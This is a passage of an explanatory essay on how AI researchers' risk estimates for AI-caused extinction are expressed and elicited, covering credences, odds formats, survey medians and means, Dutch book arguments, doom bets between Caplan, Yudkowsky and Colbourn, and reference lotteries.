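# How AI researchers' risk estimates are asked for and expressed: bets, imagined draws and ranges

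## What a researcher's risk estimate is meant to express

An AI researcher's risk estimate is the probability the researcher assigns to some AI-caused disaster, most often human extinction. The usual slang for it is p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Researchers give these figures in interviews and social media posts, and one series of surveys has collected thousands of them. These figures express people's beliefs, and people have long disagreed about how a belief should be turned into a number.

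One estimate drew unusual attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave in line with human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right. In the post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally thinks "it is >10% within the next decade". He was referring to future systems, and he considers the risk from today's models low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

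If everyone is still alive at the end of the decade, that would not show that Hubinger was wrong, since an event with a probability of 10%, or even 30%, usually fails to happen. Nor would it show that he had misdescribed his own opinion in 2026. An estimate can be a poor guide to the world and still accurately report what somebody believes, just as "I'm fairly sure I locked the door" can be a true report from a person who left it open. So we can already ask what would have to be true of Hubinger, on the day he wrote the post, for "more than 10%" to be the right description of his belief and "about 3%" the wrong one. Introspection alone doesn't obviously settle this, because people notice that they are worried or nearly certain, but few notice a percentage.

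### Credence, frequency and chance

Hubinger was reporting a *credence*, the standard word for a person's degree of belief in a claim. It is usually expressed as a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A credence belongs to a particular person at a particular time. Two people can have different credences in the same claim without either having made a mistake, because they may have different evidence or weigh it differently.

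"Probability" can also mean a frequency or a physical chance. A frequency is the share of cases in some group that turn out a certain way, such as the share of patients who die during a given operation. A physical chance is a feature of a process in the world, such as the tendency of a radioactive atom to decay within the hour. Frequency, physical chance and credence can all differ for a single coin. Someone tosses a fair coin, catches it and covers it. The frequency of heads over many tosses is about one half. The physical chance of heads was one half while the coin was in the air, but it is now either 0 or 1 because the coin has landed. An onlooker's credence in heads is still one half, unless they peeked, in which case it is close to 0 or 1.

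Human extinction has no meaningful frequency, since it has never happened and could happen only once. It may have a physical chance, if the future is undetermined in the way an atom's decay is, but nobody knows how to measure it. A person who thinks the present state of the world already fixes the outcome can still have a credence of 10% in extinction, just as someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can have a credence of one half that it landed heads.

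The remaining possibility is that these estimates express credences, and even their critics classify them that way. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls them "subjective credences" that rest mostly on priors and judgment, and complains that the public mistakes them for expert measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A wild guess can still be a sincere credence, though perhaps not a very stable one.

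### The claim behind the number

A credence is always in a particular claim, and it is easy to lose track of which one. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger was more specific than most, giving an outcome (all humans killed) and a deadline (a decade). News reports still altered the estimate. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and the article's opening sentence added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept the "more than" but presented the 10% as the chance that AI *could* kill everyone, which follows the looser half of Hubinger's own wording. The chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone may be much larger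 than the chance that it does so.

Read literally, "more than" sets a floor and no ceiling, so it fits a credence of 11% as well as one of 80%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave a floor, "at least a 10% chance" of extinction, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range, 10% to 25%, for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a single figure of 99.99% (both are in Scribner's list). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger's post, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction", but called the current pace of AI "frankly terrifying", according to Zeteo. These people may differ only in how carefully they were speaking, or they may hold different kinds of belief, some of which no single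 percentage can express.

### Percentages, odds and "1 in X"

A credence is commonly written as a percentage, as "1 in" some number, or as odds. A credence of 5% is 1 in 20, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. The odds against an event compare the probability that it doesn't happen with the probability that it does, here 95% to 5%, or 19 to 1. People often misread "1 in 20" as "20 to 1", but the 20 includes the one case in which the event happens, which the 19 in the odds leaves out. In general, a probability *p* is 1 in 1/*p*, and the odds against are (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1. Hubinger's threshold of 10% is 1 in 10, or 9 to 1 against.

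The formats carry the same information, but a disagreement can look tiny in one and huge in another. Yampolskiy's 99.99% seems close to 99%, yet as odds the two are 9,999 to 1 and 99 to 1 in favour, roughly a hundredfold difference. Similarly, 1% and 0.01% are less than a percentage point apart but equal 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Most public argument about AI extinction uses percentages, which show the gap between 10% and 50% clearly but obscure the gap between a small risk and a negligible one.

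### What researchers answer when surveys ask them

The best-known collection of such answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round, which was everyone it could find contact details for among recent authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal. It received 2,778 replies and reports a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, and the group paid people to take part. The results of the 2024 round had not appeared when AI Impacts wrote the FAQ.

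Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave random subsets of respondents different versions of many questions, because wording can change answers considerably. The extinction question had three versions. The main one asked what probability people put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment ...", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted this question, reports that 1,321 people answered the original, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version added a limit of a hundred years. AI Impacts reports that all three versions had medians of 5% or 10%.

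The median and the mean are so far apart because a few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, which is higher than eight of the ten answers. If the highest answer were 40% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 11.2% and the median would still be 5%.

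The mean also depends on the format, though here the median does not. If the same ten researchers write their beliefs as "1 in X", the average X is about 34, and 1 in 34 is roughly 3%. If they instead write odds in favour, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1 and 5% becomes about 0.05 to 1, the average is 0.99 to 1, or very nearly 50%. The same ten beliefs thus give a mean of 3%, 16% or 50%, while the median is 5% every time. The mean of the percentages has a natural meaning, as the credence a person would reach by giving each of the ten answers equal weight, but it can be very sensitive to the answer of 90%.

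Neither average is a belief that the profession holds, though headlines in January 2024 treated the median as one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up their common theme as researchers thinking "there's a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity", which also leaves out the half of the question about disempowerment. The answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues report that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. Even among the 68.3% of respondents who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

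Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the median of 5% are probabilities of different events, so we can't conclude from them that he is about twice as worried as a typical researcher. Everyone dying within ten years is one of the ways in which "extinction or disempowerment, at any date" could happen, so a consistent person must give the broader event at least as high a probability. Hubinger's answer to the ESPAI question would therefore also be above 10%, and might be far above it.

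The ESPAI figures are only modest evidence about the actual risk from AI, because the respondents, as Grace and colleagues point out, are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. The figures are better evidence of what AI researchers believe, although 85% of the people contacted did not reply, and those who already feared AI may have been keener to take part. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the headline figure to a concerned minority, though it doesn't show how nonrespondents would have answered.

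Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range ran from 5%, which was the ESPAI median, to 95%. Most of these people had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to, so they should not be treated as representative of AI researchers in general. Their question also differed from ESPAI's, since it set a deadline and did not require AI to be the cause. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, a distinction that is lost when a single percentage covers both outcomes.

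The audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher estimates. Before the event, its median answer was in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The study attributes the gap from the ESPAI results partly to a self-selected audience, but it also changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of a blank for any number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the gap reflects a difference in belief.

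A respondent who typed "5" into the ESPAI form could have meant several things by it, as could Hubinger with his 10%. There are five main proposals for how to express such a belief. The first ties the number to betting, so that a credence of 10% means the person considers 9 to 1 against to be fair odds and would be equally willing to take either side of the bet. The second uses a comparison with an imagined random draw, or reference lottery. For example, the person might judge whether extinction seems more or less likely than pulling a red ball from an urn with ten red balls in a hundred. The third is to give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Its defenders think that the evidence often fails to single out one number, and that "between 5% and 30%" can be the more honest answer. The fourth is to give a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order credence, which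 records how plausible the person finds 2%, 10% or 40% as the right figure. Finally, some critics hold that nobody should express a belief about AI extinction as a probability at all, which would make Wolfe's "I don't know" a better answer than Hubinger's.

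## The case for one number, fixed by the odds a person would accept

In the late 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently arrived at nearly the same account of degrees of belief. Both took a person's degree of belief to be a fact about how that person would bet. Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it came out in 1931, a year after he died. De Finetti published his version in 1930.

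*The subjective theory*, by Gillies, recounts that Ramsey considered two more direct ways to measure belief before he turned to behaviour. The first was a "psychogalvanometer", which might measure the strength of a belief from the body, but nobody has one. The second was introspection, which might work if stronger beliefs came with stronger feelings. Ramsey thought this plainly false, because people have almost no feeling about the things they take for granted, which they believe most firmly. Gillies is nearly certain that a slice of bread will nourish him and not poison him, yet he has no feeling of conviction as he cuts it. Ramsey instead described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Betting is the kind of action that most easily yields a number.

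If Ramsey was right, Hubinger doesn't have to find a percentage by introspection. "More than 10%" describes his belief correctly if, at odds of 9 to 1 against extinction, he would rather bet on extinction than against it. But whether anybody could sensibly make such a bet is a serious problem.

### From a price to a credence

Suppose a contract pays £1 if it rains in London tomorrow and nothing otherwise. On the betting view, a person's credence in rain is the number *p* for which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the contract at £*p*. Someone with credence *p* expects the contract to pay £*p* on average, so they expect to gain by buying at any lower price or selling at any higher one, and are indifferent only at £*p*. At a price of £0.10, the buyer risks £0.10 to win £0.90, which matches the 9 to 1 odds in Hubinger's threshold.

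The person has to name a price before learning whether they will buy or sell. In Gillies's version, a psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B for his price, and only then decides whether he is buying or selling, and how much. If Mr B knew he would be buying, he would name a price below his real opinion, and if selling, a price above it. Because he doesn't know, he does best to be honest. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who must value a share without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell. He adds that real dealers quote two prices, one for each side, and defenders of ranges think beliefs often work that way too.

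De Finetti later described a version with no opponent, which the essay *What Is Probability?* summarises from his 1974 treatise. In it, you are due to receive $100 tomorrow if some event has happened, and you name the guaranteed sum today that you would find just as good. If you name $30, your credence is 30%. De Finetti would not accept "I don't know the probability" as an answer, because a probability already expresses what a person thinks in their present state of ignorance. By that standard, Jason Wolfe's "I don't know what my probabilities are" shows discomfort, not the absence of a credence, since Wolfe would still have to take or refuse any sum offered. A fair objection is that a person forced to choose will choose something, and might choose differently tomorrow. De Finetti did not think that people have exact probabilities in mind either. Gillies quotes him calling exact values a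 "fiction", but a fruitful one, because it lets us do the mathematics as long as we remember that the results are only as precise as the beliefs that went in.

### The Dutch book

So far, Mr B can name any prices he likes. The Dutch book argument is meant to show that his prices must obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose them money whatever happens.

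Suppose Mr B prices the rain contract at £0.60 and sets the same price for a contract that pays £1 if tomorrow is dry. Ms A sells him both.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Mr B pays for the two contracts | £1.20 | £1.20 |
| The rain contract pays him | £1.00 | £0.00 |
| The dry contract pays him | £0.00 | £1.00 |
| His result | −£0.20 | −£0.20 |

He also loses money if his prices are too low. If he values each contract at £0.40, Ms A buys both from him for £0.80 and collects £1 tomorrow, so he again loses £0.20. He avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to exactly £1.

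A similar trick works on anyone who prices a narrow claim above a broader one that includes it. Suppose Mr B prices a contract on rain in London at £0.12 and one on rain anywhere in England at £0.05. Ms A sells him the London contract and buys the England contract from him, so he pays her a net £0.07. If it rains in London, both contracts pay and the payments cancel. If England stays dry, neither pays. If it rains in Leeds but not London, he owes Ms A another £1. He loses at least £0.07 in every case. The same reasoning applies to Hubinger's ten-year estimate and the broader ESPAI question.

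The Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, as Gillies calls it, generalises these examples. A set of prices is safe from every Dutch book if and only if it satisfies the axioms of probability: no price is below 0, a certainty has a price of 1, and when two events can't both happen, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices. Such prices are called *coherent*.

Two people can hold very different probabilities and both be coherent. De Finetti (1989), in *Probabilism*, an essay first published in 1931, imagined a numerologist who gives the lottery numbers 7 and 39 probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10 of coming up. The numerologist is coherent as long as he gives the pair at least 7/10. (The chance that at least one number fails to come up can't exceed 1/10 plus 2/10.) De Finetti was happy to call this man crazy, but held that no experience could prove his probabilities wrong. Yampolskiy's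 99.99% for an AI catastrophe is coherent if he gives 0.01% to there being none, and someone who swapped those figures would be coherent too. A Dutch book, which exposes contradictions within one person's opinions, can't settle a disagreement between two people.

The theorem also doesn't show that incoherent people will lose money. Most of them never meet a Ms A, and those who do can walk away after the first contract. Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing. Philosophers still disagree about what he meant to prove with it. Many defenders of the argument now treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuations. A rain contract and a dry contract together are worth exactly £1, but Mr B values them separately at a total of £1.20, which is a contradiction whether or not anyone exploits it. Ramsey himself moved away from a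 purely psychological reading of probability, and in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, he treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, interprets the argument as a way of judging credences by the choices they lead to, and argues that it fails.

The argument also assumes that a person already has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a given bet. It shows how such prices must relate to each other, but not why someone without them should adopt them.

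### When a price misreports a belief

Ramsey saw that betting is an imperfect way to measure belief. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and offering a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure. He compared this last problem to measuring an electric field by placing a charge in it, which disturbs the field.

Large stakes can badly distort a price. Suppose someone has savings of £500, thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and values each doubling of their money equally. They would pay at most £191 for a contract that pays £500 if it rains, as if their credence were 38%. They would not sell the same contract for less than £309, as if their credence were 62%. For a contract that pays £5, the two limits are £2.49 and £2.51, so the distortion almost disappears.

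De Finetti's early papers therefore used small sums of money. Ramsey objected that people can't be bothered with trifles, and wanted to measure stakes in utility, meaning how much a person values an outcome. Gillies sides with de Finetti. He doubts that anyone can measure the value of an hour's swimming and an hour's reading on one scale, and thinks a psychologist can usually find a sum large enough to make the person betting think but too small to hurt him. De Finetti had his students price the results of Italian football matches in this way, and invited the porter, who knew the most about football and nearly always won.

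Some people won't bet at all, or would find it distasteful to bet on a disaster. Ramsey answered that everyone bets constantly, in a sense, since a person who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. We can also ask people what price they would accept without making them trade, though they lose nothing by misstating a hypothetical price, and Gillies grants that the method needs a cooperative subject.

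Bets can change your beliefs in two ways. First, the offer itself can seem to carry information. If a stranger offers you generous odds that your train will be on time, you may suspect that the stranger has heard about a delay. Naming the odds before you know which side of the bet you will take helps with this. It doesn't help with the second problem, which is that a bet can give you a reason to change the outcome, as when you bet that you will finish a book by June and then work harder to win.

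Small stakes also fail when money is worth more, or less, if the event happens. Fire insurance is the familiar case. A householder who thinks a fire has a 1% chance may gladly pay well over £0.01 for each £1 of cover, because a pound is worth more to someone whose house has burned down. Let *v* be the value of an extra pound if the event happens and *w* its value if it doesn't. Someone who buys at price *q* gains 1 − *q* in the first case and loses *q* in the second, so they are indifferent when *pv*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*wq*. Rearranged, this gives

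*q* = *pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

If a pound is worth the same to a person whether or not there is a fire, the price equals their credence. If a pound is worth three times as much to them after a fire, a credence of 1% produces a price of about 2.9%.

### Why a payout on extinction has no value

An extra pound is worth nothing to anybody after human extinction, so *v* is 0 and the price is 0 for every credence short of certainty. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 99% chance should both refuse to pay anything for a contract that pays out when everyone is dead. Both should also be glad to sell such contracts at any price, since they will never have to pay. So no sensible trade would show whether somebody who says "9 to 1 against" means it.

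A winning bet on extinction would also never be paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* describe the objection that a bet's fair price measures the probability that the event happens *and* the prize is paid. For rain, this is nearly the same as the probability of the event alone, but for extinction it is zero. The encyclopedia suggests that this makes the betting account incomplete for events nobody can verify. Gillies himself thinks betting can't measure belief in a universal scientific law.

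Permanent disempowerment, the other half of the ESPAI question, is less clear-cut, because people might survive it and still have uses for money. But anyone pricing the contract would have to guess how much money would be worth then and whether anyone would enforce the debt.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

A bet on extinction can still work if the person who expects humanity to survive pays the pessimist now. The pessimist pays back a larger sum later if humanity is still here. If the pessimist is right, she will have had the money to use before the extinction.

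Caplan (2017), an economist who considers AI doom fanciful, made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI is likely to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan says he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if the world had ended.

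To see what credence would make such a deal worthwhile, let the pessimist receive *x* now and owe *y* after *T* years if humanity survives. Her credence in extinction is *p*, so she expects to repay (1 − *p*)*y* on average. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate, above inflation, at which she would exchange present for future money if she were sure of surviving. To her, *x* today is worth *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* in *T* years. She breaks even when *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* = (1 − *p*)*y*, which gives

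*p* = 1 − *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *y*.

For the 2017 bet, *x* is $100, *y* is $200 and *T* is 13 years. At a real interest rate of 0, the break-even probability is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. At 3%, $100 grows to about $147 and the break-even probability is 27%. At 5%, it grows to about $189 and the break-even probability is 6%. Just below 5.5%, the $100 doubles and the break-even probability reaches zero, so the deal suits even a borrower who sees no risk of extinction.

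If we take 3% as the right rate for both men and ignore every other motive, Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet implies a credence of at least 27%, and Caplan's implies one of at most 27%. These bounds are wide, since Caplan would have accepted the same bet with a credence of 26% or of one in a billion.

We could try to narrow the bounds by varying the repayment until the pessimist is indifferent. At a discount rate of 3% over 13 years, a borrower who is certain of survival should agree to repay up to $147 for $100 now. A 5% credence in extinction by then raises the limit to $155, and 10% raises it to $163. But a borrower who is certain of survival and has a discount rate of 3.4% would also agree to repay about $154. The median ESPAI answer of 5% therefore changes the deal about as much as a 0.4 percentage point difference in the discount rate, and nobody knows an individual's discount rate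 that precisely. Bets like this can identify people who expect extinction soon and with high probability, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing a credence of 5% from 0.

### Loans, defaults and other motives

Scott Sumner, another economist, asked under Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from an ordinary loan: "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" His question exposes a weakness in the break-even calculation. A bank that lends $100 at a real rate of 3% is owed $147 in 2030 if humanity survives, and gets nothing if it doesn't. Caplan is owed $200 on the same condition. A pessimist who can borrow from the bank should do so instead, whatever her credence, because extinction would cancel either debt. The same problem applies to Caplan, whose other investments would also be worthless to him after extinction. He calls the deal "primarily a bet that annualized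 real interest rates stay below 5.5%". So the bet bounds the pessimist's credence only if she has no cheaper way to borrow, and the optimist's only if he has no equally good way to invest.

The lender must also worry about default. If he gives probability *d* to not being repaid even though humanity survives, he expects to receive (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*y*. At 3%, Caplan needed (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to be at least 73%. A lender would accept the same terms whether he feared a 20% chance of extinction and no default or a 20% chance of default and no extinction. Making the borrower set the repayment aside would protect him, but then she couldn't spend that money before the end, which is all she stood to gain.

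Yudkowsky's reasons for betting were also unusual. In a comment on the announcement, he wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he had the half-joking idea of using Caplan's winning record to improve humanity's chances of survival. The written terms include this reason. The bet therefore doesn't establish that Yudkowsky's credence was 27% or 50%.

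One reader mentioned an older bet that avoids payment after extinction in a different way. He had given Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was *not* destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the probability of that combination below 1%. But the bet covers survival only if such an AI is created, so he could also put the probability below 1% because he thought it would never be built.

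### Bets since 2017

Later bets have used larger sums and shorter terms. In 2024 Vasco Grilo described one he had made to raise money for animal welfare, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet, with Caplan. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan says that until then nobody but Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him.

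| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humanity survives | Term | Break-even at 0% | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 50% | 27% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | 50% | 44% | 40% |

The interest rate matters much less over such a short term, and doubling a sum in under four years is equivalent to a real rate of about 20% a year. Taken at face value, then, Colbourn's acceptance is much stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's was. It also fits the median date for human extinction that he gave in 2024, which was a little after January 2028.

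His other comments undermine most of this. Colbourn expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the period of the 2024 bet if humanity survived. On that expectation, *x*(1 + *r*)^*T* is larger than *y*, and the break-even probability is below zero. An investor with the same expectation and no fear of AI could have taken the same bet. Colbourn also thought that money for PauseAI would do much more good in 2024 than later, and said that his major motivation was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks turned him down because he lacked a steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% and might become more expensive. At 10%, he would still have owed only about €14,200. Much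 of the difference between that and what he agreed to repay under the bet seems to be what he was willing to pay for publicity, and some commenters complained that bets made for publicity are worse evidence of what people believe.

Grilo's calculations show that the lender's side of a bet can reveal little about the lender's estimate of extinction risk. Assuming his money would otherwise earn 5% a year, he needed to receive 60% of the promised sum on average, and he expected to receive 90%. He put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, so almost all of the 10% he didn't expect to receive was an allowance for other things going wrong.

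Repayment has been hard to guarantee. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but was told that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Putting money in escrow would tie it up, and an automated cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the debt. In March 2025, another post linked to the Grilo bet provided a legal template for a conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom.

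Caplan draws a broader conclusion from how rare these bets are. He thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so. How fair this is depends on how likely the person thinks extinction is. At a real interest rate of 3%, someone who gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in yearly interest than someone who gives it none, which would hardly change how they live. Someone who gives it a 99% chance should be willing to promise more than $13,000 in ten years' time for $100 today. *You can't really bet on doom* retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer science professor who put the chance at 99% within ten years or so, then avoided Bloom's questions about whether he was saving for retirement.

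The essay offers several explanations that don't assume pessimists are insincere. A pessimist who is right about extinction but expects it a few years too soon loses the bet and then dies. Strange financial behaviour also makes people lose the trust of colleagues and funders, whom many of them are trying to persuade. People who learn that they have a fatal illness change their non-medical spending surprisingly little, though nobody thinks they doubt the diagnosis.

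## The case for comparing the risk with an imagined random draw

When people name a price for a bet, the price reflects how they feel about money as well as what they believe. In a reference lottery, the person names no price and instead chooses between winning a prize if the uncertain event happens and winning the same prize if a chance device with known probabilities, such as an urn of coloured balls, gives a particular result.

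### Matching a belief to an urn

Suppose we want to know someone's credence that it will rain in London tomorrow. We offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if she pulls a red ball, without looking, from an urn of 100 balls. We start with 50 red balls. If she prefers the urn, she thinks rain is less than 50% likely, so we cut the number of red balls to 25. If she now prefers to bet on rain, her credence is above 25%, and we try 37. We keep narrowing the range until she doesn't mind which bet she gets. If that happens at 30 red balls, her credence in rain is 30%. Seven choices are enough to find her credence to within one percentage point.

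Many economists treat this procedure as the definition of a credence. Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame (2022), in *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?*, credit the definition to a 1963 paper by Anscombe and Aumann. Their example is rain at noon, six months from now, in a small village in Burkina Faso. Someone who gives this a probability of one half would be just as happy to win a prize if it rains there as to win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads.

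### Why the prizes have to be equal

Let *p* be the person's credence in rain and *k* the share of red balls. Let *W* be how much she values ending up with the prize, and *L* how much she values ending up without it. The bet on rain is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* to her, and the bet on the urn is worth *kW* + (1 − *k*)*L*. The difference is

(*p* − *k*)(*W* − *L*).

She would rather win than not, so *W* − *L* is positive, and she prefers the bet on rain exactly when *p* is greater than *k*. Risk aversion can shrink *W* − *L*, but it can't change which bet she prefers. The person with £500 in savings thought rain had a 50% chance but would pay only £191 for a contract worth £500 if it rained. If both bets have a £500 prize, she is indifferent between them at exactly 50 red balls.

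In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found experimental evidence that people report their beliefs as if they were neutral about risk when their reward is a better chance of a fixed prize instead of a larger sum of money.

The number of red balls should also be the same whatever the prize is, and Ronayne and colleagues tested this. They showed people a box of 20 balls with only ten visible, three red and seven yellow, so it could hold anywhere from 3 to 13 red balls. For prizes of $1, $5 and $20, participants chose between a draw from this box and a draw from each of seven fully visible boxes, which held from 2 to 14 red balls. The prize doesn't affect what is in the half-hidden box, so each person should have switched boxes at the same point every time, but two thirds didn't. Among those who were attentive, made rational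 choices at each prize level and understood basic probability, about half still didn't.

Ronayne and colleagues conclude that about half of their subjects have no subjective probabilities, even leaving aside the inattentive and irrational ones. This may be too strong. Someone who can't decide whether the half-hidden box is better than a box with six red balls might, on a whim, choose one for $1 and the other for $20, which would suggest that their credence is vague rather than missing. Even so, the visible boxes differed in steps of two balls, or ten percentage points, which is twice the median ESPAI answer. If many people are this unsteady about a box of balls, we shouldn't expect a comparison with an urn to show whether their credence in extinction is 5% or 8%.

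### The probability wheel

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, have used reference lotteries since at least the 1970s. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at the Stanford Research Institute used structured interviews, conducted by a trained interviewer. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes the group's favourite tool, a wheel with a blue sector, an orange sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer adjusts the size of the orange sector until the client thinks the pointer is as likely to land on orange as the event is to happen. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer the wheel to an urn because clients find it easier to picture and because it also shows the probability that the event doesn't happen.

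Their manual includes a worked interview with Ed, a manager estimating the yearly sales of a new product. Ed can win an imaginary $1,000 by betting either that sales will exceed 1,000 units or that a wheel will stop on orange. When the wheel is 20% orange he bets on sales, and when it is 80% orange he bets on the wheel. At 35% he hesitates but stays with sales, and at 45% he says he would flip a coin. But when the interviewer returns to the same bet later, Ed settles at 65%. He also first gives sales above 3,000 units one chance in ten, but later prefers betting on a wheel that is 5% orange. The interviewer tells him that early answers given as odds often overstate the chance of extreme outcomes.

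Ed's stake in the outcome also makes it hard for him to bet. When asked to bet on sales below 800, he answers, "I don't like to bet on that kind of thing", because he wants management to approve the product. The interviewer tells him to imagine that he has moved to another part of the company and is only watching. Researchers at AI companies could also find it hard to bet against their own work, and campaigners against AI could have the opposite difficulty.

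The interviewer can also keep the wheel fixed and change the event. For extinction, the interviewer would set the wheel at 10% and ask by what year extinction becomes that likely, instead of choosing a year and adjusting the wheel. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment comparing the two methods on quantities other than extinction. Adjusting the wheel was slightly more accurate and slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

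### Why the prize on survival always wins

Equal prizes remove the effect of risk aversion only if the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. The householder who gives a fire a 1% chance, but values money three times as much after one, will be indifferent at about three red balls instead of one. The price she would pay for insurance has the same error.

For extinction the error is total, because a payout has no value when nobody is alive to spend it. Let *p* be someone's credence in extinction by a certain date, and suppose both prizes are due after that date. A prize is worth *u* to her if she survives and nothing otherwise. If she is certain of extinction, every prize is worthless to her. Otherwise, she will always prefer an urn with a single red ball to a prize for extinction. A prize for survival is worth (1 − *p*)*u*. If a share *k* of the balls in the urn are red,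 the urn prize is worth *k*(1 − *p*)*u*, because she has to draw a red ball and survive to enjoy it. She will therefore prefer the survival prize for every *k* below 1, whatever *p* is.

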